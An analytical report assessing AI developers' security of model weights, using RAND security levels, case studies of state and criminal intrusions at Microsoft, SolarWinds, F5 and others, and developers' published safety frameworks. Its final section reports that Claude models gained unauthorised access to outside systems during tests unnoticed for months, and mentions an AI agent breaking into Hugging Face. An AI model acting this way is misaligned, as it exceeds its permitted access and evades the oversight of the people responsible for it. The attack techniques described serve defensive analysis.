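Patching quickly protects an AI developer mainly against amateurs and, to a lesser extent, crime syndicates. It can't stop a state attacker with a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet, so the developer has to detect the intruder or rely on defences that still work after a machine is compromised.

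### Machines with no path to the weights

All these figures arguably cover the wrong machines. Qualys counts a flaw on a receptionist's laptop the same as one on a server that holds model weights. If the laptop cannot reach the server, a long delay in patching it hardly matters. Qualys finds that only a fraction of highly exploitable flaws are a real risk once other defences are considered.

RAND's SL3 controls are meant to create this kind of separation. Weights stay in a small number of central locations, on machines that don't also run less secure workloads. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy them. Other researchers could run their own code on the weights, but a limit on outgoing data would make copying very slow. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 accounts could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, so a thief would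 need about 130 years to copy it with one account, or two years and seven months with all 50. RAND recommends assuming that a tenth of the file would be enough to be useful, and a thief with all 50 accounts could copy that much in about three months.

Under such controls, a company's average patch delay is weak evidence of how safe its weights are. The objection is much weaker at SL1 and SL2. At SL2, the whole development team may have direct access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers, so many more machines can reach the weights.

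A company also can't easily be sure that a machine has no path, because the path can be a password or an administrator's permissions instead of a network connection. At LastPass, it ran through unpatched software on an employee's home computer, which no scan of the company's machines would have included.

Ordinary patching can leave a flaw open even when only a few machines are sensitive. Qualys found a 9% chance that a machine was still open to a given flaw after a year. If the 20 people who may copy the weights each had one laptop, and each laptop independently had that 9% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one was open. A developer could avoid this by blocking machines with overdue patches, but it would have to block those of senior staff too.

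Separation also depends on software that needs patching. A flaw in the server that limits outgoing data could let an intruder remove the limit, and flaws in login systems, hypervisors and edge devices could also weaken the separation. Qualys reports that the longest delays are on deeply embedded systems with high privileges, which security teams rarely own. Published averages mostly don't separate these systems from laptops, so they may understate the delay on the machines that matter most.

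The servers that hold the weights are production systems, and at every security level RAND allows more time to patch these than to patch laptops. A developer can meet every deadline and still keep its weights on the machines it patches last.

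## Intrusions into large technology companies

Large technology companies resemble AI developers more closely than the average organisation in a scan database does, because they can afford specialist security staff and own things that states want. The public record on six intrusions between 2009 and 2025 is good enough to judge how much patching systems, detecting intruders and removing them mattered there.

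The victims were Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft (twice), SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks, and F5, whose appliances direct and filter internet traffic. "Not disclosed" marks points the victims have not publicly explained.

| Victim and attacker | Way in | Dwell time | Who noticed | What was taken | Access kept or regained | Would faster patching have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
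| Google, 2009: Chinese group (Operation Aurora) | Zero-day in Internet Explorer | Not disclosed | Google | Intellectual property, amount not disclosed; limited data from two Gmail accounts | No known return | No, the patch came later |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020: Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) | Unknown, three candidates | Nearly two years | FireEye, a customer | Emails and probably source code, amount unknown | Kept until discovery | No, according to SolarWinds |
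| Nvidia, 2022: the group Lapsus$ | Not disclosed | About a week, according to the group | Not disclosed | Staff credentials and company data, 1 terabyte according to the group | No known return | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2023: Chinese group (Storm-0558) | Forged login tokens; theft of the signing key unexplained | At least 31 days in mailboxes; unknown for the key | US State Department, a customer | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | Tried to return, no known success | No |
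| Microsoft, 2023–2024: SVR (Midnight Blizzard) | Guessed password on an old test account | Six to seven weeks | Microsoft | Senior staff's emails and access to some source code, amount not disclosed | Yes, with secrets from the stolen emails | No |
| F5, 2023–2025: suspected Chinese group | F5's own exposed software, according to people it briefed | 19 to 22 months | Not disclosed | Some source code and details of unfixed flaws, amount not disclosed | Kept until discovery | Probably |

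### The stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing that user's password.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 was forging login tokens with a key that Microsoft had issued in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens, it also worked for companies and government departments. The group could open essentially any mailbox on the service, anywhere in the world. It chose 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and the mailboxes it opened included those of the US commerce secretary and the US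 ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major incidents.

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department did on 15 June, when a rule its security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged unusual access to the department's mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and Microsoft could not give them past records because it had not collected any.

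The intrusion continued after it was detected. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or taken over a device, and it invalidated the key on 24 June, nine days after the first alarm. During the last four of those days, the group got into six more State Department accounts.

The known activity in the mailboxes began on 15 May, which gives a dwell time of 31 days. But Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier. The 31 days may therefore reflect how far back the logs went rather than how long the intruders had been there. Similarly, Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken its data on 21 June, but logs later showed that the first access was on 6 June.

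Nobody knows how long the group had held the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who copied the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer. Nine months later it had not confirmed any of them. In September 2023 it had announced that the group probably found the key during an earlier intrusion, in a crash dump, which is a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board considered the unexplained theft serious because a company that does not know how it lost a key cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed it.

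Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's network earlier, between April and August 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and given an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device. The group used the device to capture a token and enter the network as that employee. If it took the key then, it had the key for 22 to 26 months before anyone noticed. Microsoft's patching and dwell-time statistics would not have included the device before the acquisition.

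### What the Board judged avoidable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but ran into difficulties. That same year it stopped replacing consumer keys, because replacing them by hand had contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old and no system to recognise tokens it had not issued. It also had not updated the software that should have distinguished consumer keys from business keys.

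Some of this criticism is hindsight, because reviewers who start from a disaster can always find mistakes that led to it. The criticism that Microsoft kept the key past its retirement date is stronger, because Microsoft set that date itself. Microsoft's leading theory is that the group obtained the key no earlier than April 2021. If so, retiring the key in March as planned would have made the stolen copy useless.

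Other cloud providers already had defences against this kind of theft. Where it can, Google records each token it issues in a database, so its systems reject a forged token even if the signature is valid. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, which limits the damage from losing one. Amazon derives keys that can authorise only a specific action. The Board found that each technical measure it recommended was already in use at one or more major providers, so what it asked of Microsoft was feasible. Its descriptions of these systems come from interviews with the providers, who have an incentive to describe their own security favourably.

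The Board also wants providers to log all access to signing keys and keep the records for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key in use from 2016 to 2023, a provider would have to keep the first records for at least nine years, rather than the usual 90 days.

### Google in 2009

Google rebuilt its login systems because it had been hacked. In January 2010 it announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. They had also got into two Gmail accounts but had seen only basic account details and subject lines. The campaign, Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen other companies. The intruders used a zero-day in Internet Explorer that Microsoft did not patch until 21 January 2010, so installing patches immediately would not have kept them out.

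The Board reports that the intruders in 2009 wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and how companies managed the keys behind login cookies. Google's threat analysts later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the same group. If they are right, the group studying login keys in 2009 had a working Microsoft key by 2023. Google redesigned its systems to counter that threat, but the Board found that Microsoft had not given such work enough priority.

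A company can therefore learn from a serious intrusion, though the evidence that Google's redesign works is limited. No comparable theft at Google has become public since, but one could have stayed secret. Nobody outside Microsoft would have known about Storm-0558 if the State Department had not paid for better logs.

### A backdoor in a signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. Intruders used Orion to reach SolarWinds' customers. The United States has officially linked the intruders to the SVR, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. According to SolarWinds' May 2021 findings, the intruders obtained credentials and studied the company's systems for at least nine months. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They then installed a tool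 that added a backdoor, SUNBURST, while SolarWinds' build system was turning the source code into a finished program. They never altered the stored source code, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds itself then distributed the backdoor in its software updates. Krebs on Security (2020) quotes the security company FireEye as finding updates that contained the backdoor and had a valid SolarWinds signature from March to May 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Customers that installed their Orion updates promptly that spring got the backdoor and those a year behind did not, although the prompt customers would have looked better defended in patching statistics.

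Patching quickly still makes sense, since attacks on old flaws are far more common than poisoned updates. But a company that installs updates quickly is relying on its suppliers' security as well as its own, which limits what a good patching record can prove.

SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in, but it named three likely routes: a zero-day vulnerability in another company's product, a guessed password, or a deceived employee. It ruled out a known, unpatched vulnerability. A company that expects lawsuits would prefer to rule that out, but SolarWinds' investigators included CrowdStrike and the accounting firm KPMG, and nothing in the public record contradicts the finding.

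FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. According to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), a compilation of the company's statements, SolarWinds did not recognise at the time that earlier incidents were related to SUNBURST.

The estimated dwell time grew as the investigation went on. In January 2021 SolarWinds dated the first suspicious activity to 4 September 2019, as TechTarget reported, or about 466 days before discovery. Four months later its chief executive moved the start back to January 2019, according to Dark Reading, or about 700 days before discovery. The first figure was too low by a third, even though the company had expert help and a strong incentive to investigate thoroughly. Dwell times that companies publish soon after a discovery are best read as minimums.

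SolarWinds also never learned exactly what it had lost. It found traces of files that it believes contained source code, and signs that the intruders had moved files to a server they could use to send them out, but it could not recover the files' contents. An AI developer in the same position might know that someone had assembled a very large file but be unable to prove that it held the weights.

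### The flaw in F5's own product

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that intruders had long-term access to its systems. They had downloaded part of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. People whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg anonymously, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet against its own advice to customers.

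The intruders then moved to F5's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people said they were waiting for F5 to delete its logs, which companies often do after about a year because storage is expensive. If so, even the year of logs that Mandiant recommends keeping would have expired before anyone looked. The same people said the intruders used BRICKSTORM and worked for the Chinese state, which a Chinese official denied.

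Of the six cases, F5 is the one a patching statistic explains best. That explanation is uncertain because "vulnerable" could mean a missing patch, a bad configuration or both. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* notes that attackers were exploiting a critical BIG-IP flaw in late 2023, but there is no public evidence that F5's intruders used it. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) lists better automation of patching and inventory among the improvements made since, which suggests that patching was at least part of the problem. F5 also routinely advises keeping the appliances' management pages off the public internet. If the exposed software was one of those pages, following that advice would have kept the intruders out even without the patch.

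F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, described the company's controls as "strong in some places and not in others", an unevenness that an average patching figure would not show.

The theft also put F5's customers at risk, because the intruders had details of flaws for which no patches existed yet. F5 released updates when it disclosed the breach on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. The US Justice Department had approved delaying the announcement, according to F5's regulatory filing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Mandiant has found that the BRICKSTORM group steals source code to look for flaws, then uses those flaws against the supplier's customers.

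F5 said in October 2025 that it knew of no attacks using the stolen information about flaws. Almost a year later, it warned that attackers were already exploiting a critical zero-day in BIG-IP (Paganini, 2026, *F5 BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited in Zero-Day RCE Attacks*). The warning is weak evidence that the stolen code helped the attackers, because people had been finding and attacking flaws in BIG-IP long before the theft.

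### Simple methods against wealthy companies

Nvidia had annual revenue of about $27 billion when Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers, broke into its network in February 2022. In 2023 a London court found that two British teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, including the one on Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and were publishing them online. It did not explain how they got in, so outsiders can't judge whether a patch would have stopped them.

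The group claimed to have had access for about a week and to have taken 1 terabyte. Nvidia did not confirm the amount, and young extortionists have reason to exaggerate. If the claim is true, they took nearly two-thirds as much data as the published weights of Kimi K3 contain, so the size of a weights file might not have stopped them from taking it.

Weeks later, Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. RAND cites that theft and Operation Aurora as examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

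The SVR's method at Microsoft was just as simple. In late November 2023, its hacking group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, tried common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. The group got into an old account on a test system that had no multi-factor authentication, and from there reached the email of senior managers and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024.

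RAND's classes depend on an operation's resources, and nobody outside the attacking groups knows their staffing or budgets, so the following classifications are judgements.

| Intrusion | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google | OC4 | A zero-day and a campaign against more than two dozen companies |
| SolarWinds | OC4 or OC5 | Almost two years of work, custom tools and a rehearsal |
| Nvidia | OC2 or the low end of OC3 | A small group without state support, and about a week of access |
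| Microsoft, Storm-0558 | OC4 | Expert knowledge of login systems, and a group active since about 2000 |
| Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard | OC4 | An intelligence service able to exploit the stolen emails for months |
| F5 | OC4 | Specialised malware and the patience to wait out the logs |

SolarWinds is the hardest intrusion to assign to an OC level. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated in 2021 that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, which is the scale of an OC5 operation. But Microsoft was one of the victims, so it had an incentive to make the attacker seem formidable. The attackers also spread their resources across many targets, whereas an OC5 operation concentrates on one.

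Midnight Blizzard and probably F5 show that an OC4 operation may not need OC4 skills to get in. Each of RAND's operation classes includes the abilities of those below it, and a state has no reason to use a zero-day when guessing a password will work. In both cases, a wealthy company had apparently failed to apply a basic control everywhere, and a state took advantage. The controls were multi-factor login and prompt updates, which are both on RAND's checklist for SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs.

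The intruders' later steps were harder than getting in. An amateur who guessed the same password might not have known how to get from a test account to the managers' mail. Fixing the basic security failures would have blocked these entries, but it would not have made either company safe from a state prepared to try other methods.

### What the intruders did not reach

Three of the victims reported no evidence that intruders had compromised certain important assets. Microsoft said in March 2024 that it had found no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had compromised the systems it runs for customers. SolarWinds found no trace of SUNBURST in more than 70 other products. F5 said it had no evidence that the intruders reached the source code of NGINX, its widely used web server software. Two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, found no sign that anyone had tampered with F5's code or release systems.

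Separating systems from one another probably helped. But F5 was relying on the logs that still existed, and the intruders had reportedly waited for the older ones to expire, so its finding of "no evidence of access" is much weaker than it would be if the records covered the whole intrusion.

The intruders also did not always go after the most valuable thing they could reach. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 limited its own targets to reduce the chance of detection. The group could have opened many more mailboxes and used the key on other Microsoft services, so the small number of victims is not evidence that Microsoft's defences contained the damage.

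The clearest failures involved small items that gave wide access, such as one signing key at Microsoft and one build system at SolarWinds. A limit on outgoing data that could catch someone copying the weights would miss the theft of a key, because a key is so small. An AI developer also has keys, administrator accounts and build systems that control access to the weights, and a thief might go after those first.

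### How the cases compare with the three measures

Faster patching would probably have helped in one of the six cases, F5, and might have helped at Nvidia. Google's intruders exploited a software flaw for which no patch existed. As far as anyone knows, late patching played no part in the other three. Storm-0558 used a stolen key and a flaw on Microsoft's servers that only Microsoft could fix. Midnight Blizzard used a weak password. SolarWinds ruled out a known flaw as the way its attackers got in, and its customers were compromised by installing an update from SolarWinds.

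Attackers exploited a flaw to get in in two or three of the six intrusions. That is close to Verizon's 31%, but the sample is too small to make the agreement meaningful. The lack of data on the controls that failed matters more. Verizon publishes patching figures, but no public statistic covers the average age of companies' signing keys, the share of forgotten test accounts without multi-factor login, or how often a buyer inspects the laptops of a company it has just acquired. An AI developer could have excellent patching figures and still be weak in all three areas.

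Dwell times in the five state-backed cases vary widely. Storm-0558's known access to mailboxes and Midnight Blizzard's access to email both lasted much less than the 122-day median that Mandiant reports for espionage. The intruders at SolarWinds and F5 stayed about five times the median. The start date of the Google intrusion is not public. A developer that planned for the median would have been badly unprepared for two of the four intrusions with known durations.

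Even a short dwell time was long enough for the theft. Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department within weeks. Customers discovered two of the four intrusions for which the discoverer is known. An AI developer has less chance of such a warning from outside, because customers can see suspicious behaviour in their own mailboxes or on their own servers but could not see someone copying the developer's weights.

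Midnight Blizzard is the clearest case of renewed access. In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group was using secrets from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, access to other systems, and that it had reached some source code. The group's password spraying had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. At the time, Microsoft had disclosed the intrusion and was defending against the group. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* had warned during the SolarWinds campaign that removing these intruders would be highly complex and that they probably had other ways in.

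Both state groups had also broken into Microsoft before. The SVR had viewed some of Microsoft's source code during the SolarWinds campaign three years earlier, and Storm-0558 had been in its network in 2021. The groups came back because Microsoft still had what they wanted, and neither appears to have used a backdoor that Microsoft had missed.

### Attempts that failed

Famous intrusions are a biased sample because they became famous by succeeding, and failed attacks don't get official reviews. At the rate RAND estimates, one of the most capable states could run more than 1,000 OC4 operations in a decade. Five known successes against large technology companies could be most of the total or a small fraction of it, since many would have remained secret. The cases are good evidence of how such companies fail, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

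Some failed attempts are on record. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, Storm-0558 tried to make new tokens and couldn't. It also began sending phishing emails to regain access to the mailboxes it had lost, and the Board reports no success. Microsoft took the change of method as a sign that its fix had worked.

SUNBURST failed wherever it could not contact its operators. SolarWinds says the malware could not have affected customers who had installed the compromised version on a server without internet access. A simple restriction on outgoing traffic thus defeated an elaborate backdoor without anyone needing to know that it existed. Fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 customers were hacked, but most of the others apparently escaped because the intruders had no interest in them.

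In December 2020, Microsoft told CrowdStrike that someone had used a software reseller's account several months earlier to try to read CrowdStrike's email. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's email service, but CrowdStrike had not known about it until Microsoft's warning. Since even a leading security company can miss an attempt against itself, surveys of companies are unlikely to produce a reliable count of security failures.

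The best comparison comes from 2022, when employees of Cloudflare and of Twilio, which provides messaging services to other companies, received similar text messages linking to a fake login page. Twilio employees entered their passwords, and the intruders reached customer data. At least 76 Cloudflare employees received the messages and three entered their passwords, but the intruders could not get in because logging in also required a physical security key that works only with the genuine site.

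## What is known about security at AI developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists ten security controls in its February 2026 risk report, including hardware login keys, which kept intruders out of Cloudflare in 2022. Other developers also describe their security tools and the attackers they hope to stop. Outsiders mostly have no record of how well these tools work, so the best evidence comes from incidents that the developers or the press have made public.

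### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic keeps its more capable models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which does not map directly onto RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, the weights should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Those attackers include criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and insiders without special access.

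Anthropic's security promise excludes attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, by about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks out of zero-days, and by "sophisticated insiders". The last label is misleading because it refers to anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The promise therefore does not cover theft by the employees best placed to copy the weights.

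ASL-3 at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic extended the exclusion to more insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it first released models under the standard. It called the change minor and may only have wanted clearer wording, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

The exclusions limit what Anthropic promises, which is different from what its controls can stop. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by guessing a password, and a hardware key blocks a guess by a state as well as it blocks one by a teenager. Several of Anthropic's ten controls match weaknesses that mattered in earlier intrusions:

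| Anthropic's control | Purpose | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | Defeat fake login pages | Cloudflare, 2022: three employees entered their passwords, but nobody got in |
| Approval by a second employee for access to weights | Make one compromised employee insufficient | LastPass, 2022: one employee's vault opened the way to the backup |
| Login only from approved company devices | Keep stolen passwords from working elsewhere | LastPass, 2022: malware on a home computer captured the password |
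| Rejection of requests from outside approved networks | Make stolen credentials useless on the thief's own machines | Cloudflare, 2023: credentials that staff had failed to replace still worked |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the copying of multi-terabyte weights and make it easier to spot | SolarWinds, 2020: the backdoor failed on servers without internet access |

The other five controls are a list of approved programs for staff devices, restrictions on where anyone can store weights, hourly re-login for powerful cloud accounts, separation between networks, and central logs with automatic alerts. Anthropic had already announced the limits on outgoing data in its May 2025 report on ASL-3.

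A list of controls reveals little about how widely each one is applied. Microsoft used multi-factor login too, but not on the old test account that Midnight Blizzard found. Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to a security blogger's reading, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has good reason to hide its weak points from thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether, for instance, the second-employee rule covers every copy of the weights or only the main ones.

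The August report also gives reasons to expect that protecting model weights will get harder. Anthropic is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI models are improving attackers' skills faster than defences mature. Restricting legitimate access to a model's abilities, for example through stricter customer identity checks, also makes theft relatively more attractive.

Anthropic has at least one model, Model 2, that it does not sell. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi (2026), in the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the possible theft of Model 2 "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions. An unreleased model is easier to protect in one respect, because it needs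 no copies on servers that the public can reach.

### Anthropic's plans for stronger attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other developers do not.

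Under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. The argument may be right, but it means the mention of SL4 is not evidence that Anthropic has SL4 or will have it by a particular date.

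In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main effort to harden its internal systems aims to complete only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. A model that calls for SL4 could therefore exist for months before the hardening is finished. Anthropic also writes that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

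Anthropic's view of isolated networks, a central feature of SL5, shifted during 2026. *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted they were feasible within one to two years and moved staff to the hardening project instead. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not concentrated on the matching physical security, so the prototypes are an early step towards SL5, not a small version of it.

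### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each dangerous capability that a model might reach:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Substantially help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | "Security Level 2+" |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 |
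| Can automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 |

DeepMind added its own level, "Security Level 2+", which builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and mock attacks that imitate state-backed groups. DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it considers higher security unjustified because defenders could adapt to a theft and the extra controls would slow innovation.

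The framework adopts RAND's goals but not its checklists, and it leaves DeepMind a lot of freedom. DeepMind can go ahead with a model below the recommended security level if it judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches what competitors apply to similar models. If all developers reasoned like this, they could all stay at the same low level. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

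DeepMind writes that its security may often exceed the recommended levels, and that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Google's redesign of its login systems after 2009 makes the first claim believable, but the framework includes no test results that would confirm it.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's and Meta's commitments on weights are harder to compare with RAND's levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required stronger security controls once a model reached "High" capability in a dangerous field. In its framework from the same year, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and exfiltration as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially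 practicable". xAI specified a type of attacker in its 2025 framework, claiming security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models.

RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can stop, so a developer's claim fits the scale only if it names attackers.

| Developer | Closest RAND level for the claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Between SL2 and SL3 | Claims to stop criminal groups, but excludes insiders with access to weights |
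| Google DeepMind | None claimed | Recommends levels without stating which one it has reached |
| xAI | Perhaps between SL2 and SL3 | "Non-state" covers everyone from an amateur to a crime syndicate |
| OpenAI, Meta | Cannot be placed | No clear class of attacker to compare with RAND's |

Even the first row is only a promise, and nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence that its systems could stop a well-funded crime syndicate.

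### Outside estimates

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, gave the most specific public estimate in *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk (Thiergart, 2025). She said most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, while some others seemed much lower.

Thiergart described this as a personal estimation and noted that no developer states its level publicly. The task force had about 40 members from across the industry, so the estimate probably draws on conversations with people who know the systems. However, no one has published a scoring of any company against the checklist, and the estimate is more than 18 months old. Since then, developers have added controls, but they have also added data centres, and their models have become far better at hacking.

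In the same talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer with copies on laptops would not meet RAND's SL2 checklist, which requires weights to be kept on servers, so the estimate may be generous.

According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. That would put the whole industry below SL4. Anthropic's claim about its own security is more credible than its claim about competitors, because it gains little by understating its own security. It has no obvious way to inspect competitors' networks, and admitting a weakness makes it look better if they share that weakness.

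According to both sources, nobody had reliable protection against states at the time of writing. The sources provide much weaker grounds for choosing between SL2 and SL3 or for ranking developers.

### Leaks, break-ins and insiders

No developer has announced a theft of frontier weights by an intruder in 2026. The public incidents at AI developers are mostly of other kinds:

| Incident | Who did it | What they obtained | Weights? |
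|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Somebody with approved access | The model files, which then spread online | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | An outside hacker | Staff discussions of the company's technology | No, according to press reports |
| Google, 2022–2023 | An engineer | More than 500 confidential documents | None known |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of an early customer | A compressed copy of a model | Yes |
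| Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors at suppliers | Use of an unreleased model | No, according to Anthropic |

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen. OpenAI may have judged the risk correctly, but the case shows that a year without publicly reported breaches may still have included one.

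Thiergart recounted that a Google engineer took over 500 documents related to chip design. According to the 2024 US indictment, the engineer copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account over about a year. Limits on outgoing data would be unlikely to catch this, since 500 documents take up very little space compared with a set of model weights. Such limits would be much more useful against theft of the weights.

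An AI agent also broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The company runs the main website for sharing AI models, and it hosts some private models as well as the public ones that anyone may download, which are the majority. A developer's attackers may now include software that works without much human direction. RAND's classes describe an attack by the number of people and the time it requires, so they are hard to apply to such an agent.

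In four of the five incidents in the table, the people responsible already had some legitimate access, either to the developer's systems or through a customer or supplier. In Verizon's data on ordinary companies, by contrast, exploited software flaws are the most common way in. Five cases are too few to give a rate, and a leak that appears online is much easier to notice than a theft by a state. Still, these incidents give developers good reason to worry about insiders, and Anthropic's promise excludes insiders with access to weights.

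### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The incident closest to a theft in 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private online channel devoted to unreleased models, and apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones, according to The Next Web. It showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove it had access.

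Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group's guess drew on information other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its account.

Anthropic's August risk report describes an incident in the same month. Contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to rud.is, the model was reachable for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights or customer data. This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported, since both involve Mythos Preview and a supplier, but nobody has confirmed this and the accounts of the method differ.

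Ninety minutes is an excellent response time, but it is measured from when Anthropic found out. The two weeks before that are closer to a dwell time, and happen to match Mandiant's median of 14 days for ordinary organisations. One case isn't enough to establish that Anthropic is typical, but it shows that an outsider can use a closely guarded model for days without the developer stopping it.

Using a model is also much less serious than having its weights. Anthropic could end the access by cancelling a key, and its monitoring and other safeguards apply to ordinary users. Zvi's main worry about the incident is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights, but it takes many exchanges, which the developer's records will include.

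### How slowly developers noticed their own agents

Most public evidence about monitoring at AI developers concerns AI agents that the developers themselves were running. In 2026 several of these agents acted on real computer systems without permission.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The earliest case took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office. The letter was written by critics of the company, but they cite Anthropic's own account as their source for the delay. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

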